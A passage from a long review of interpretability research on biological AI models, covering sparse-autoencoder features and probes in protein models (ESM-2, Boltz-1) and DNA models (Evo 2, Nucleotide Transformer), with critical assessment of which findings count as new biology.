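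BinProp can only find ideas that a language model can put into words, so it could miss the concepts that Schut and colleagues were looking for. But it produces descriptions, which their vectors lack, and it needs only an engine's moves. Press and Golubev's scoring method would also suit concept vectors. A researcher could write down what a vector seems to mean, apply that description to positions not used to find the vector, and check whether it picks out the better move.

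## Proteins: features in ESM-2 and structure-prediction models

Researchers who find an odd feature in a protein model can look it up in databases that biologists have built over decades, or test it on a real protein. These are better options than the chess researchers had, since they could score their grandmasters only against AlphaZero's own moves. Protein researchers have relied heavily on the databases and have done very little testing.

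### Learning biology by filling in blanks

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, folded into a particular shape. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, and a protein language model is a network trained on millions of these strings. ESM-2 learned by filling in blanks. Training hides about 15% of the amino acids in a protein, according to *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), and the model predicts them from the rest. The aim is to lower the loss

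$$L = -\sum_{i \in B} \ln p(a_i \mid \text{visible amino acids})$$

where $B$ is the set of blanks and $a_i$ is the amino acid that belongs in blank $i$. A model that spreads its guess evenly over all 20 kinds has a loss of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, per blank. One that gives the right amino acid a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

The training data don't include proteins' shapes or functions, but both affect the amino acid sequences. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein, although they are 80 places apart in the chain. If a mutation flips one charge, the related proteins that survive will often have flipped the other too. A model that has learned this pairing can use the amino acid at one position to predict the one at the other. Similarly, a protein that binds a zinc atom needs cysteines or histidines at particular spacings,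 so recognising a zinc site helps the model predict hidden amino acids there.

There is good evidence that protein models pick up such patterns. The review *From conservation scores to language models* cites an analysis of attention heads, the components that determine which other positions influence the numbers at each position. In some heads, up to 63% of the strong connections joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* adds that ESM-2 models that fill in blanks better also support better structure predictions. The review warns that such evidence doesn't prove that a model relies on structure when it makes a prediction. Even if it did, that wouldn't be new biology, because biologists were already using ordinary statistics to find positions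 that mutate together.

### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou studied the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. They ran five million proteins through it, trained 20 SAEs with different settings on each of its six layers, and kept one SAE per layer. Up to 2,548 SAE features in a layer matched one of the 433 Swiss-Prot annotations. The same test on the model's own neurons gave at most 46 matches.

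Those two numbers exaggerate the difference, because each layer has 10,240 features and only 320 neurons. As percentages, they are 25% and 14%. A better comparison is the number of distinct annotations matched, which was up to 143 for features and 15 for neurons. A larger dictionary has more chances to match, but equally large SAEs trained on shuffled weights matched no biological annotations, so the matches mostly reflect what ESM-2 learned. About two thirds of the annotations had no matching feature.

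The 2,548 features matched 143 annotations, an average of about 18 features per annotation. Some features are more specific than the database's annotations. For example, Simon and Zou found three that were active at slightly different places around the site where kinases, a type of enzyme, attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Three other features matched TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped proteins. One was active almost exclusively on these receptors (an F1 of 0.998), while the other two were also active on other barrel-shaped proteins.

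Steering is harder with proteins than with text. Researchers can keep a text model's feature strongly active throughout a passage, but few protein features stay active across a whole domain, so Simon and Zou changed features at single positions. In their glycine experiment, the effect carried over to later repeats and weakened with each one. This suggests that ESM-2 uses those features, though the example is very simple. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, noted that a repeated glycine is easy to read from the sequence, and asked how steering would work for something like a kinase. Simon and Zou acknowledge that more complex cases still lack clear measures of success.

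The reviewers also asked why the study used only the smallest model. In a revision, Simon and Zou added the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 and found substantially more interpretable concepts in it.

### From an active feature to a missing label

Feature 939 in ESM-2's fourth layer is active on a single amino acid at a fixed place in the Nudix box motif. Simon and Zou looked at the proteins on which the feature was most active, and all but one, B2GFH1, had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The sequence around the position where the feature was active in B2GFH1 closely resembled the labelled Nudix boxes in the other proteins, and the protein's InterPro entry confirmed that it has the motif.

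This fills in a missing annotation, but a routine search might have found it too. The reviewers on PREreview asked whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have led to the same label through the protein's relatives, and whether the label was already in TrEMBL, the automatically annotated companion to Swiss-Prot. The feature would be much more valuable for proteins on which sequence searches find nothing.

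The sugar-binding hypothesis from the same study has less evidence. Most of the proteins that activated the relevant feature had no labelled binding sites. Simon and Zou noticed that each labelled site in one protein was next to a position where the feature was active, and suggested corresponding sites in the others.

Nobody can check 10,240 features this way by hand. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the work with a pipeline that has three parts:

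- It compares features with more than 20 sources of annotations, including hierarchical codes. A feature that is active on two subtypes of a domain may match neither of them well, but it can match the code for the group that contains both.
- It takes the regions where a feature is active in different proteins and tries to superimpose their three-dimensional shapes. If they line up, the feature picks out a consistent piece of structure, whether or not any database has a name for it.
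- A language model writes a description of the feature.

The pipeline found at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains mainly by shape. These are probably real gaps, because superimposing shapes is close to the right test for such labels, though they concern known types of domain.

Silberg and colleagues also tried the features on unannotated metagenomic proteins, which researchers know only from DNA collected in places such as soil and seawater. Of the 10,240 features, 615 picked out consistent shapes, which linked at least 8,077 of these proteins to better-known ones. Any claim about what the linked proteins do is still a hypothesis, because proteins with similar shapes can have different functions.

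### General features and family features

Adams and colleagues found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a combination of features that are active only on one family of related proteins and features that are active on the same pattern in unrelated proteins. The family-specific features may reflect little more than memorization of that family, so the others are better candidates for general rules.

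Adams and colleagues' study differs from Simon and Zou's mainly in how it uses the features. Besides characterising them, the team trained linear probes on their strengths to predict properties of a protein, such as how well it withstands heat or where in the cell it ends up. Each weight in these probes belongs to a feature that a biologist can look at in InterProt, a viewer the team released, whereas each weight in a probe on raw activations belongs to a number that has no meaning by itself.

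The probes recovered sequence patterns that biologists already associated with these properties. Some other features had predictive value but no known function, and Adams and colleagues suggest they may reflect unknown mechanisms. But proteins from heat-loving microbes are often related to each other, so a feature that only detects their family could predict heat resistance without being connected to its cause.

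In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) used two further designs. Some of their SAEs work on a single summary of the whole protein instead of one amino acid at a time, which makes broad functions easier to find but doesn't show which part of the protein is responsible. They also trained transcoders, which take the input to one part of the network and predict that part's output, instead of reconstructing the activations they receive as SAEs do. Transcoder features therefore describe a step of the computation.

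According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the features in this study most often represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. These results recover known biology and fit the view that protein models store a great many family patterns, although Simon and Zou say it is still unclear what share of features store them.

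### Models that predict shapes

ESMFold uses the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 to predict how a protein folds, and *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained on that version. These SAEs have a Matryoshka design, in which features are arranged in nested groups and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own. This tends to put broad features in the smallest group and finer ones in the rest.

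Boltz-1, another structure predictor, is an open-source relative of AlphaFold. Models like this hold numbers for each amino acid and for each pair of amino acids. *PairSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to the numbers for pairs. Jedryszek and Crook instead studied SAEs with 2,048 features, applied to the numbers for single amino acids at layer 20 of the 48 in Boltz-1's main trunk.

Much of their paper is about which features are worth the cost of examining. Running their odd-one-out test on 141 features with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 5,640 requests and cost $28.76, or $1.69 for each of the 17 features that passed. Screening all 2,048 features would cost roughly $420, which is cheap for biology research.

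Jedryszek and Crook tried to reduce the cost by screening only features that recurred when they retrained the SAE from other random starts. This lowered it to $0.33 per pass, excluding the extra training runs, which would probably have cost more than the filter saved. The filter also discarded four of the five passing features for functional sites. They checked whether those four, and a zinc feature that narrowly failed the odd-one-out test, recurred as groups of directions instead of individually, and found no evidence that they did.

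A simpler filter, which kept features whose active positions mostly held the same amino acid, did better. It recovered 14 of the 17 passes from only 25 features. But Jedryszek and Crook thought of it after seeing these results, and it may work partly because the language model also relied on repeated amino acids. In the 150 trials where the odd one out had the same most common amino acid as the other examples, the language model was right 15% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

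#### Testing the names

The most useful part of the study is how it tests descriptions. One feature's description said that it detects the histidine in the HRD motif, a sequence of three amino acids at the working site of kinases. About 53% of the histidines on which the feature was active were in that motif, compared with about 0.5% of all histidines, which is a ratio of 114. A comparison with all amino acids would have given a ratio of 4,516, mostly because the feature is active on histidines and most amino acids aren't histidines. These are five of the descriptions, with each ratio calculated in the stricter way:

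| Description | Ratio (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif | 114 (68–178) | holds |
| Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 13.0 (9.2–18.1) | holds |
| Glycine in loops | 1.13 (1.07–1.19) | holds |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | fails |
| Leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix | 0.77 (0.51–1.06) | fails |

The feature with the proline description is active on 86.5% of all prolines, so it is just a proline feature, though the description sounds plausible. The glycine description barely passes, and I would not call that feature a loop feature on this evidence.

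 The ratio means that the feature's glycines are in loops only 13% more often than other glycines are.

Every description that held up recovered something already known. The test can reject a wrong name only if a database covers the claim, and several descriptions included details that no available annotation could check. The examples the language model saw for the HRD feature also included an active-site label on a neighbouring amino acid, which gave it some help. Jedryszek and Crook add that they haven't shown that Boltz-1 uses any of these features.

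### Features that match no annotation

Swiss-Prot annotations match fewer than 20% of the features in Simon and Zou's study. The rest could be noise, trivial patterns, known biology missing from the database, or new biology.

At least some of the unmatched features represent known biology. One detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a recognised structure that has no label in Swiss-Prot and occurs in proteins with different functions. Gaps like this are common in databases of short motifs. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, found 6,421 features that were active on coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids. The main database of such motifs in complex organisms has only about 350 entries, so most of the features couldn't each match a different entry, whatever they represent. About 400 of the 6,421 features, however, were active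 almost entirely on one kind of amino acid.

A flawed test can also make a feature look like noise. Jedryszek and Crook first ran their odd-one-out test with the language model limited to 16 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and it scored 17% on features that detect a single amino acid. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without these easy cases, they might have concluded that the SAE had learned nothing interpretable.

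A feature can also have a description without having a meaning. The research institute Biohub trained SAEs on ESMC, a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), a system built on GPT-5 described all 16,384 features, including 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic functions. Biohub's *ESM Atlas* lists the features for about 6.8 billion proteins. The atlas could be a very useful index, but a language model will describe almost anything on request. Five of Jedryszek and Crook's 16 testable descriptions failed, although two of those failures rest on very few examples. All 16 were for features that had already passed a screening test.

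Another objection is that matching features to annotations favours biology that people already know. Hou and colleagues point out that this method can't reveal new motifs. The bias can also enter when researchers choose an SAE, before labelling its features. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs on each layer and kept the one whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot. This could have excluded an SAE with more real but unfamiliar patterns.

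Shape offers one way around this, as in Silberg and colleagues' alignments. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* similarly looks for features that correspond to local geometry. Hou and colleagues rely on the expectation that a motif usually covers neighbouring amino acids. Their SAE, MotifAE, has an extra penalty when a feature's strengths at one position differ from those at all of the next three:

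$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha L_{\text{sparsity}} + \beta L_{\text{smoothness}}$$

With this penalty, the best feature for each of 270 known motifs had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE. Both numbers are inflated because they come from picking the best of 40,960 features for each motif, and the paper describes no separate test set for this comparison. The improvement is still informative because both SAEs had the same advantage.

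MotifAE also summarises each feature as a table of how often each amino acid appears at five neighbouring positions. One pair of features, for example, captures the pattern RRHRR. Hou and colleagues suggest that features with sharply defined patterns may be new motifs, but they leave the patterns' functions to future studies, so there isn't much of a hypothesis to test yet.

### Whether the features help with prediction

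Biologists who want only an accurate prediction often don't need an SAE. Supervised probes often do better, and older methods are also strong. For example, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that conservation scores, which measure how little a position varies among related proteins, show which positions matter about as well as their best single features, or better.

They reply that a conservation score doesn't explain why a position matters. The position could be needed for folding, for binding another molecule, or for something else. To separate these reasons, they selected 1,404 features using laboratory measurements of how mutations affect folding stability. On proteins unlike those used for the selection, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61, compared with about 0.43 for ESM-2. The selected features were more active on amino acids buried inside the protein,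 as expected, since the core is known to hold a protein together.

But the comparison is uneven, because Hou and colleagues used stability measurements to select their features, while ESM-2 was used without them. A fairer comparison would be against a probe on ESM-2's raw activations, trained on the same measurements.

Other studies suggest that SAE features can be better than raw activations in some settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-$N$ Protein Function Prediction and Design* reports that SAE features matched or beat ESM-2 baselines with as few as 24 labelled sequences. In *VFUSE*, probes for hazardous proteins worked significantly better on SAE features than on the original activations in certain parts of two protein-design and folding models. So the objection often holds, but not always. Better prediction would make SAEs more useful, but it wouldn't make a feature a scientific discovery.

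### Laboratory evidence

The closest thing to a laboratory test uses experiments that other researchers had already done. In deep mutational scanning, a laboratory makes many variants of a protein and measures how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares such measurements with features that match annotations, such as kinase domains and sites that bind the energy-carrying molecule ATP. The more positions at which a mutation weakened one of these features, the more function the protein had lost. The method was not trained on the measurements, so this is independent evidence that the features track something important. But biologists already knew that damage to these sites is harmful, so the result recovers known biology, though with better support than most such results.

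Studies that design proteins have mostly relied on computer predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* started from existing scanning data on alpha-amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch, and steered features associated with activity. This raised the predicted activity, which may differ from measured activity. Hou and colleagues used their stability features to design proteins that scored as more stable in a physics-based program, and they say experiments are still needed. Even a successful experiment might show only that steering is a good way to design proteins. It would confirm a biological claim only if researchers had stated beforehand what the feature represents and what should happen as a result.

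*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes close to such a claim. Features associated with heat resistance were active on known stabilising elements, such as the disulfide bonds that link parts of the chain, and on amino acids that nobody had characterised as stabilising. Any stabilising role for these amino acids is a hypothesis, as are the sugar-binding sites, the functions suggested for metagenomic proteins and the unexplained predictive features that Adams and colleagues found.

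None of these hypotheses has been confirmed, and no published experiment appears to have tested any of them. The nanobody hypothesis should be among the easiest to check. A laboratory could replace one of the suggested amino acids, make the altered nanobody, and measure whether it unfolds at a lower temperature.

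## Genomes: features in Evo 2 and other DNA models

There may be more left to discover in genomes than in proteins. Most human DNA doesn't code for proteins, and biologists know much less about what this DNA does than about the coding part. But features in a DNA model are also harder to interpret, because even an expert can't tell what a long string of A, C, G and T means by looking at it.

Much of the research concerns Evo 2, a foundation model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, introduced the model. The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in March 2026.

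### What Evo 2 does without interpretability

DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. ESM-2 learned by filling in blanks, but Evo 2 learned by predicting each nucleotide from the ones before it. Training lowers the average loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the nucleotide at position $t$ and $N$ is the length of the sequence. Spreading the guess evenly over four nucleotides gives a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

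The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, while the smaller has 7 billion and was trained on 2.4 trillion. The data come from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), eukaryotes such as animals, plants and fungi, and phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. They trained the model first on stretches of 8,192 nucleotides and then on gradually longer ones, so it can use up to a million nucleotides of context.

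A model like this can score a mutation without any further training. Suppose it gives three successive nucleotides probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, so the sequence has a probability of 0.36. A mutation at the second position might change these to 0.5, 0.02 and 0.6, which lowers the sequence's probability to 0.006. The score is the difference in log probability, $\ln(0.006/0.36) \approx -4.1$. A very negative score means that evolution rarely produces such a sequence, often because it doesn't work.

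Brixi and colleagues used these scores to show that Evo 2 had learned a lot of biology, including how the genetic code varies between organisms. Most organisms end a gene with one of three triplets of nucleotides (TAA, TAG or TGA), but mycoplasma bacteria use only TAA and TAG, and some ciliates, which are single-celled eukaryotes, use only TGA. When the team inserted these triplets early in a gene, Evo 2's scores correctly reflected which ones end a gene in that organism. For ciliates, the model needed 4,000 to 8,000 nucleotides of context to get this right.

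The scores also help with human mutations, even though the only human genome in the training data was the standard reference genome. The two versions of Evo 2 ranked fourth and fifth among the models tested on single-nucleotide changes in coding DNA, but Evo 2 beat every other model on noncoding changes. If superhuman performance is a reason to search a network for new knowledge, that reason is strongest for noncoding DNA.

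Evo 2 can also write DNA, one nucleotide at a time. Given part of the human mitochondrial genome, it generated 250 complete versions of about 16,000 nucleotides each, and standard software found the expected numbers of genes in them. The team also used other models to guide Evo 2's output towards DNA that is open or closed to the cell's machinery at chosen places. According to the abstract of the *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), experiments confirmed the resulting patterns. Arc researchers have since used Evo 2 to design working phages.

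An earlier study, *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, used previous Evo models in a similar way. It prompted them with the DNA around a known gene to generate new genes with a related function, because bacterial genes with related functions tend to be neighbours.

These results came from Evo 2's outputs and didn't require interpretability. A laboratory can confirm that a designed phage works without knowing why the model generated its sequence. But the results suggest that Evo 2 contains a lot of information about genomes, so it makes sense to look for that information inside the model.

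### The SAE on layer 26

Goodfire trained SAEs on several of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. It concentrated on layer 26, which had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection. Goodfire usually chooses earlier layers in language models. It suggests that a model with only four main outputs may need fewer layers to turn its internal representations into a prediction.

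At each nucleotide, layer 26 produces 4,096 numbers, which the SAE represents using a dictionary of 32,768 directions. The SAE uses the BatchTopK rule, which suits DNA because some stretches contain much more structure than others and so need more active features. The training set was a billion nucleotides, half from eukaryotes and half from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea). Goodfire wanted this mixture to produce both features specific to each group and features common to the two.

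Other researchers have used the same layer. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes new SAEs trained on it to help separate real large mutations from false ones.

### Starting from a concept

Simon and Zou could label a protein feature by giving a language model database text about the proteins that activated it. But neither a biologist nor a language model can learn much from a list of the raw DNA sequences that most strongly activate a feature. Examining 32,768 features one at a time would also be slow.

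Brixi and colleagues mostly worked in the other direction, using a method they call contrastive feature search. They began with a concept that a good DNA model should need, such as coding DNA, and looked for features that were more active on it than on a control. For each feature $i$, the method calculates

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t \in Q} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

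where $P$ is the set of positions with the concept, $Q$ is the control set and $f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$ is the feature's strength at position $t$. The researchers then examine the handful of features with the largest differences.

The subtraction is important, as a made-up example with three features shows:

| | Average in coding DNA | Average in noncoding DNA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
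| Feature B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Feature C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Feature A is the most active feature in coding DNA, but it is nearly as active everywhere else, so it may just detect that the DNA is bacterial. Feature B is worth examining instead.

The method suits DNA because genome databases mark where huge numbers of genes and other elements start and end, so both sets are easy to assemble. It also needs only a few averages for each concept. However, the largest of 32,768 differences can be large by chance, or because the two sets differ in some way unrelated to the concept. Goodfire therefore checked many of the matches with the domain-level F1 score.

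A more basic limitation is that the search can only start from concepts people already have. It could still lead to something new if the feature it finds is also active in unlabeled DNA.

### The prophage feature

A prophage is DNA that a phage has inserted into a bacterium's genome. Contrastive feature search found feature 19746, which is closely associated with prophages across many prokaryotes. In the *E. coli* genome, it is active on annotated prophages, including an old, degraded one called CPZ-55.

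The same feature is active on part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. Bacteria with this defence copy short pieces of an invader's DNA into their own genome. The pieces, called spacers, alternate with copies of a fixed repeat sequence to form a CRISPR array.

Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and doesn't just match them to memorised phage DNA. When they replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences, which match no phage, the feature was still active on them. It was also active just after the last repeat in the array, where another spacer might have been.

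The first half of that conclusion needs more evidence. Scrambled DNA doesn't come from a virus, so the feature can't be detecting viral origin from the spacer's own sequence. It probably depends on the repeats around the spacer. Evo 2 may have learned, without labels, to link spacers to prophages because both come from viruses. But the feature might instead be active on any DNA that looks out of place in its genome, including prophages, spacers and scrambled sequences. Inserting scrambled DNA outside a CRISPR array would help distinguish these explanations.

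The feature was also active in regions that geNomad, a leading program for finding viral DNA, hadn't marked as phage. These regions contained genes that often occur in prophages, such as integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. Brixi and colleagues take this as a sign that such features could improve genome annotation and help find unexplored biological systems. Some of the regions may be prophages that geNomad missed, but others may be different kinds of mobile DNA, which can also carry integrases.

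#### A test on 80 genomes

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. The feature activated cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated mainly outside the prophages.

They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. In terms of true and false positives and negatives,

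$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 stretches of DNA are prophages, and a method marks 50 stretches, 35 of them correctly. It classifies 97% of all stretches correctly, but a method that marks nothing would classify 95% correctly. The first method's MCC of 0.68 is more informative than its accuracy.

| Method | MCC |
|---|---|
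| geNomad | 0.794 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Prophage feature alone | 0.636 |

The feature did fairly well for a single direction learned without labels, but a trained classifier using the same model did better, and an existing tool beat both. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2's training data may have included too little from some bacterial groups, or that its information about prophages is spread over more than one feature. A model with only 110 million parameters, trained on bacteria and viruses, scored 0.658, so size isn't the main obstacle.

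These numbers also weaken the case that Evo 2 contains new knowledge about prophages, since it is worse at detecting them than the tools biologists already use. It could still detect particular prophages that those tools miss. Lindsey and colleagues looked for such cases by pooling predictions from all the DNA models they tested, though not from the SAE feature. They examined 305 unannotated regions by hand and classed 22 as likely phages and 92 as possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of phage DNA, were other mobile elements or were unlikely to be phages. The extra regions that Evo 2's prophage feature picked out may well be a similar mixture.

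### Exons, introns and binding sites

Eukaryotic genes alternate between exons, which the cell keeps in its final RNA message, and introns, which it cuts out. Brixi and colleagues found separate features for coding DNA, introns, the first few nucleotides of an exon, and its last nucleotide. The coding feature is active on bacterial genes as well as human ones, so it seems to represent something general about coding DNA.

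These features also correctly mapped the exons and introns of the woolly mammoth genome, which wasn't in the training data. This shows that the features aren't limited to the human genome. But the test is fairly easy if the training data included an elephant genome, because mammoths and elephants are close relatives.

The team found another feature using a separate SAE trained only on eukaryotes. The search was particularly well controlled because they introduced mutations into thousands of human coding sequences and compared versions of each gene that were otherwise identical. The feature is most active on mutations that create an early stop signal and on frameshifts, which insert or delete nucleotides in numbers that aren't multiples of three. Cells translate DNA in triplets, so a frameshift changes how they read everything after it. The feature may represent how damaging a mutation is,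 or just that the sequence no longer looks like a normal gene.

Some Evo 2 features match known binding sites for transcription factors, the proteins that attach to DNA and control when genes are active. In *E. coli*, other features correspond to helices and sheets, two common shapes in folded proteins, although the model was trained only on nucleotides.

Researchers have found similar features in different models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) found features for transcription-factor binding sites in a much smaller network. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* describes features for these sites in Borzoi, a model trained on laboratory measurements of gene activity. It also describes features for transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves.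 A feature that appears in several models is less likely to be an accident of one network, but biologists are also more likely to have noticed it already.

All of these results recover known biology. In the abstract of the Evo 2 preprint, the model "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features", while in the *Nature* abstract it learns "representations associated with biological features". The second wording is better, because contrastive feature search shows only that a feature and a concept occur together. None of the features described so far explains why Evo 2 beats other models on noncoding mutations.

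#### A wider benchmark

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested more systematically how well SAEs recover human annotations from Evo 2. SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and 26 of them had an F1 above 0.7. Intermediate layers worked particularly well, and training on several species and on longer stretches of DNA also helped SAEs recover human concepts.

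This is good evidence that the Evo 2 results weren't limited to a few attractive examples. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are the best way to extract the information, because an SAE's larger dictionary gives it more chances to match. Lindsey and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing a single SAE feature with a trained classifier, and the feature did worse.

*Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes an SAE tool for DNA models, describes the tool as a first step that has not been fully validated for biological discovery, and the same caution would suit most work in this area.

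### A tree of life on a curved surface

An SAE describes activations with separate directions, but a model may represent some knowledge as a shape that no single direction captures. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) looked for such a shape in how the model represents species. Knowing the species helps predict the next nucleotide, so training favors inferring it from the DNA already processed.

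The researchers took more than 2,400 bacterial species from a database that measures how far apart they are on the evolutionary tree, based on mutations in 120 genes. They sampled random stretches of 4,000 nucleotides separately for each species, because if they had compared the same gene across species, similar DNA would have produced similar activations whatever Evo 2 had learned. They then averaged the layer 24 activations from the second half of each stretch to get one point per species in activation space.

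To measure distances between the points, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links. Suppose the angle between species A and B is 20° and the angle between B and C is 25°. If A and C aren't neighbours and the shortest path between them goes through B, the distance is 20 + 25 = 45°, even if the direct angle is 35°. Measuring distance this way follows a curved surface, just as the distance between two cities is measured over the ground and not through the Earth.

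These path lengths rose in proportion to evolutionary distance for all but the most distant pairs. Nearly all the exceptions involved the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

Goodfire also found that most of this structure is flat. It trained a transformation that reduced the activations to 10 dimensions, where distances had a correlation of 0.98 with those on the evolutionary tree. These dimensions accounted for about 70% of the variation between species. For branches the researchers left out of training, the correlation was about 0.9, so the transformation hadn't just memorised the species it was trained on.

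However, Evo 2 may have recovered the tree from fairly simple statistics that biologists already knew reflect ancestry. Related bacteria have similar proportions of G and C, and tend to use the same triplets when several would encode the same amino acid. Goodfire predicted genomes' positions in the 10-dimensional map from how often combinations of up to four nucleotides appear in each genome, with a correlation of about 0.9.

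A discovery would require a case where Evo 2 and the accepted tree disagree and independent evidence supports Evo 2. The Mycoplasmatales don't provide one, since Goodfire suggests the method of linking neighbours may fail for such an unusual group. The 10-dimensional map would be a poor place to look for one, because Goodfire trained it to reproduce the accepted tree.

Goodfire says that SAEs don't capture curved structures well and that finding this one took a lot of manual work. An SAE might divide the surface into many small features, each for a group of species, and researchers who examined them one at a time wouldn't see how they fit together.

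### Contamination and local patterns in Nucleotide Transformer

Nucleotide Transformer is another family of DNA models. *Decode-gLM* (2025), a preprint from the University of Oxford, trained SAEs on several sizes of the model and matched the features to more than 100 kinds of annotation. A control with a randomly initialised model confirmed that the features came from training.

One feature unexpectedly detected the CMV enhancer, a piece of DNA that increases gene activity and comes from a human virus, although the training data were supposed to contain no viral genomes. The researchers traced the feature to the data and found contamination in the reference databases. Biologists often put this enhancer into laboratory DNA to switch genes on, which is one way it could end up in a sequencing sample.

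This result is unusually solid because anyone can check it in the databases without relying on the model. It is about the databases rather than biology, but it is still useful because other researchers rely on the same records, and developers who exclude dangerous viruses need to know whether the exclusion worked. Evo 2's developers checked theirs by showing that the model predicts eukaryotic viruses badly, and a search for viral features could be a second check. An ordinary sequence search would also have found the CMV enhancer, but only if somebody had thought to look for it.

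The Oxford team also steered the model by strengthening a feature for antibiotic resistance. This moved the model's predictions towards A1408G, a mutation in bacterial RNA that protects against aminoglycoside antibiotics. The result shows that the feature affects the output in a sensible way, but the mutation was already known.

Steering Evo 2 has proved difficult. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a website for exploring the features in about 100 bacterial genomes, says that the SAE can control features to generate specific DNA sequences. Goodfire, however, reports only early signs of success and says that steering Evo 2 is considerably more complex than steering a language model.

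*Hidden State Genomics* trained SAEs on all 24 layers of a 500-million-parameter version of Nucleotide Transformer. Matching the features to annotations of regulatory DNA gave inconsistent results from layer to layer, and the matches weren't enough to establish what the features do.

They then compared DNA that binds cisplatin, a cancer drug, with DNA that doesn't. They built a graph linking sequences to their active features, selected the most central features, and changed them to see the effect on a separate classifier of cisplatin binding. Suppressing features could remove the signal entirely, while features associated with binding raised the prediction gradually and in combination.

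The researchers conclude that the model mostly represents detailed local patterns, and captures less of how distant stretches of DNA jointly control a gene. This is compatible with the Oxford results, since many annotations mark short, local patterns. But it limits what anyone can learn about gene regulation from this model, because even a better SAE can't extract information the model doesn't contain.

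### EVEE: explaining human mutations

Doctors who sequence a patient's DNA compare its variants (differences from the reference genome) with ClinVar, a database of variants and their effects on health. The effect is uncertain for roughly 2 million of its 4.2 million entries. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* presents EVEE, a public website that predicts the effect of every variant in ClinVar and offers a possible explanation. Goodfire developed the method with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

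Goodfire's method uses probes on Evo 2's activations instead of SAE features. One probe predicts whether a variant causes disease, based on how it changes the activations in the surrounding DNA. The probe uses the covariance between these changes across positions, because averaging them would lose information about which changes occur together. Suppose each position has two numbers. One sequence has (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both average to (0.5, 0.5), but the two numbers are high together only in the second. Their covariance is −0.25 in the first sequence and 0.25 in the second, so the probe can tell them apart.

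The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-nucleotide variants and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it wasn't trained on. An overall AUROC includes many easy comparisons, because a mutation that cuts a protein short is far more likely to be harmful than one that leaves the protein unchanged. Goodfire reports that the probe also beats other methods when comparing mutations of the same type, which is more impressive. Brixi and colleagues warn that ClinVar favours well-studied variants, so the probe could perform worse on variants whose effects are uncertain.

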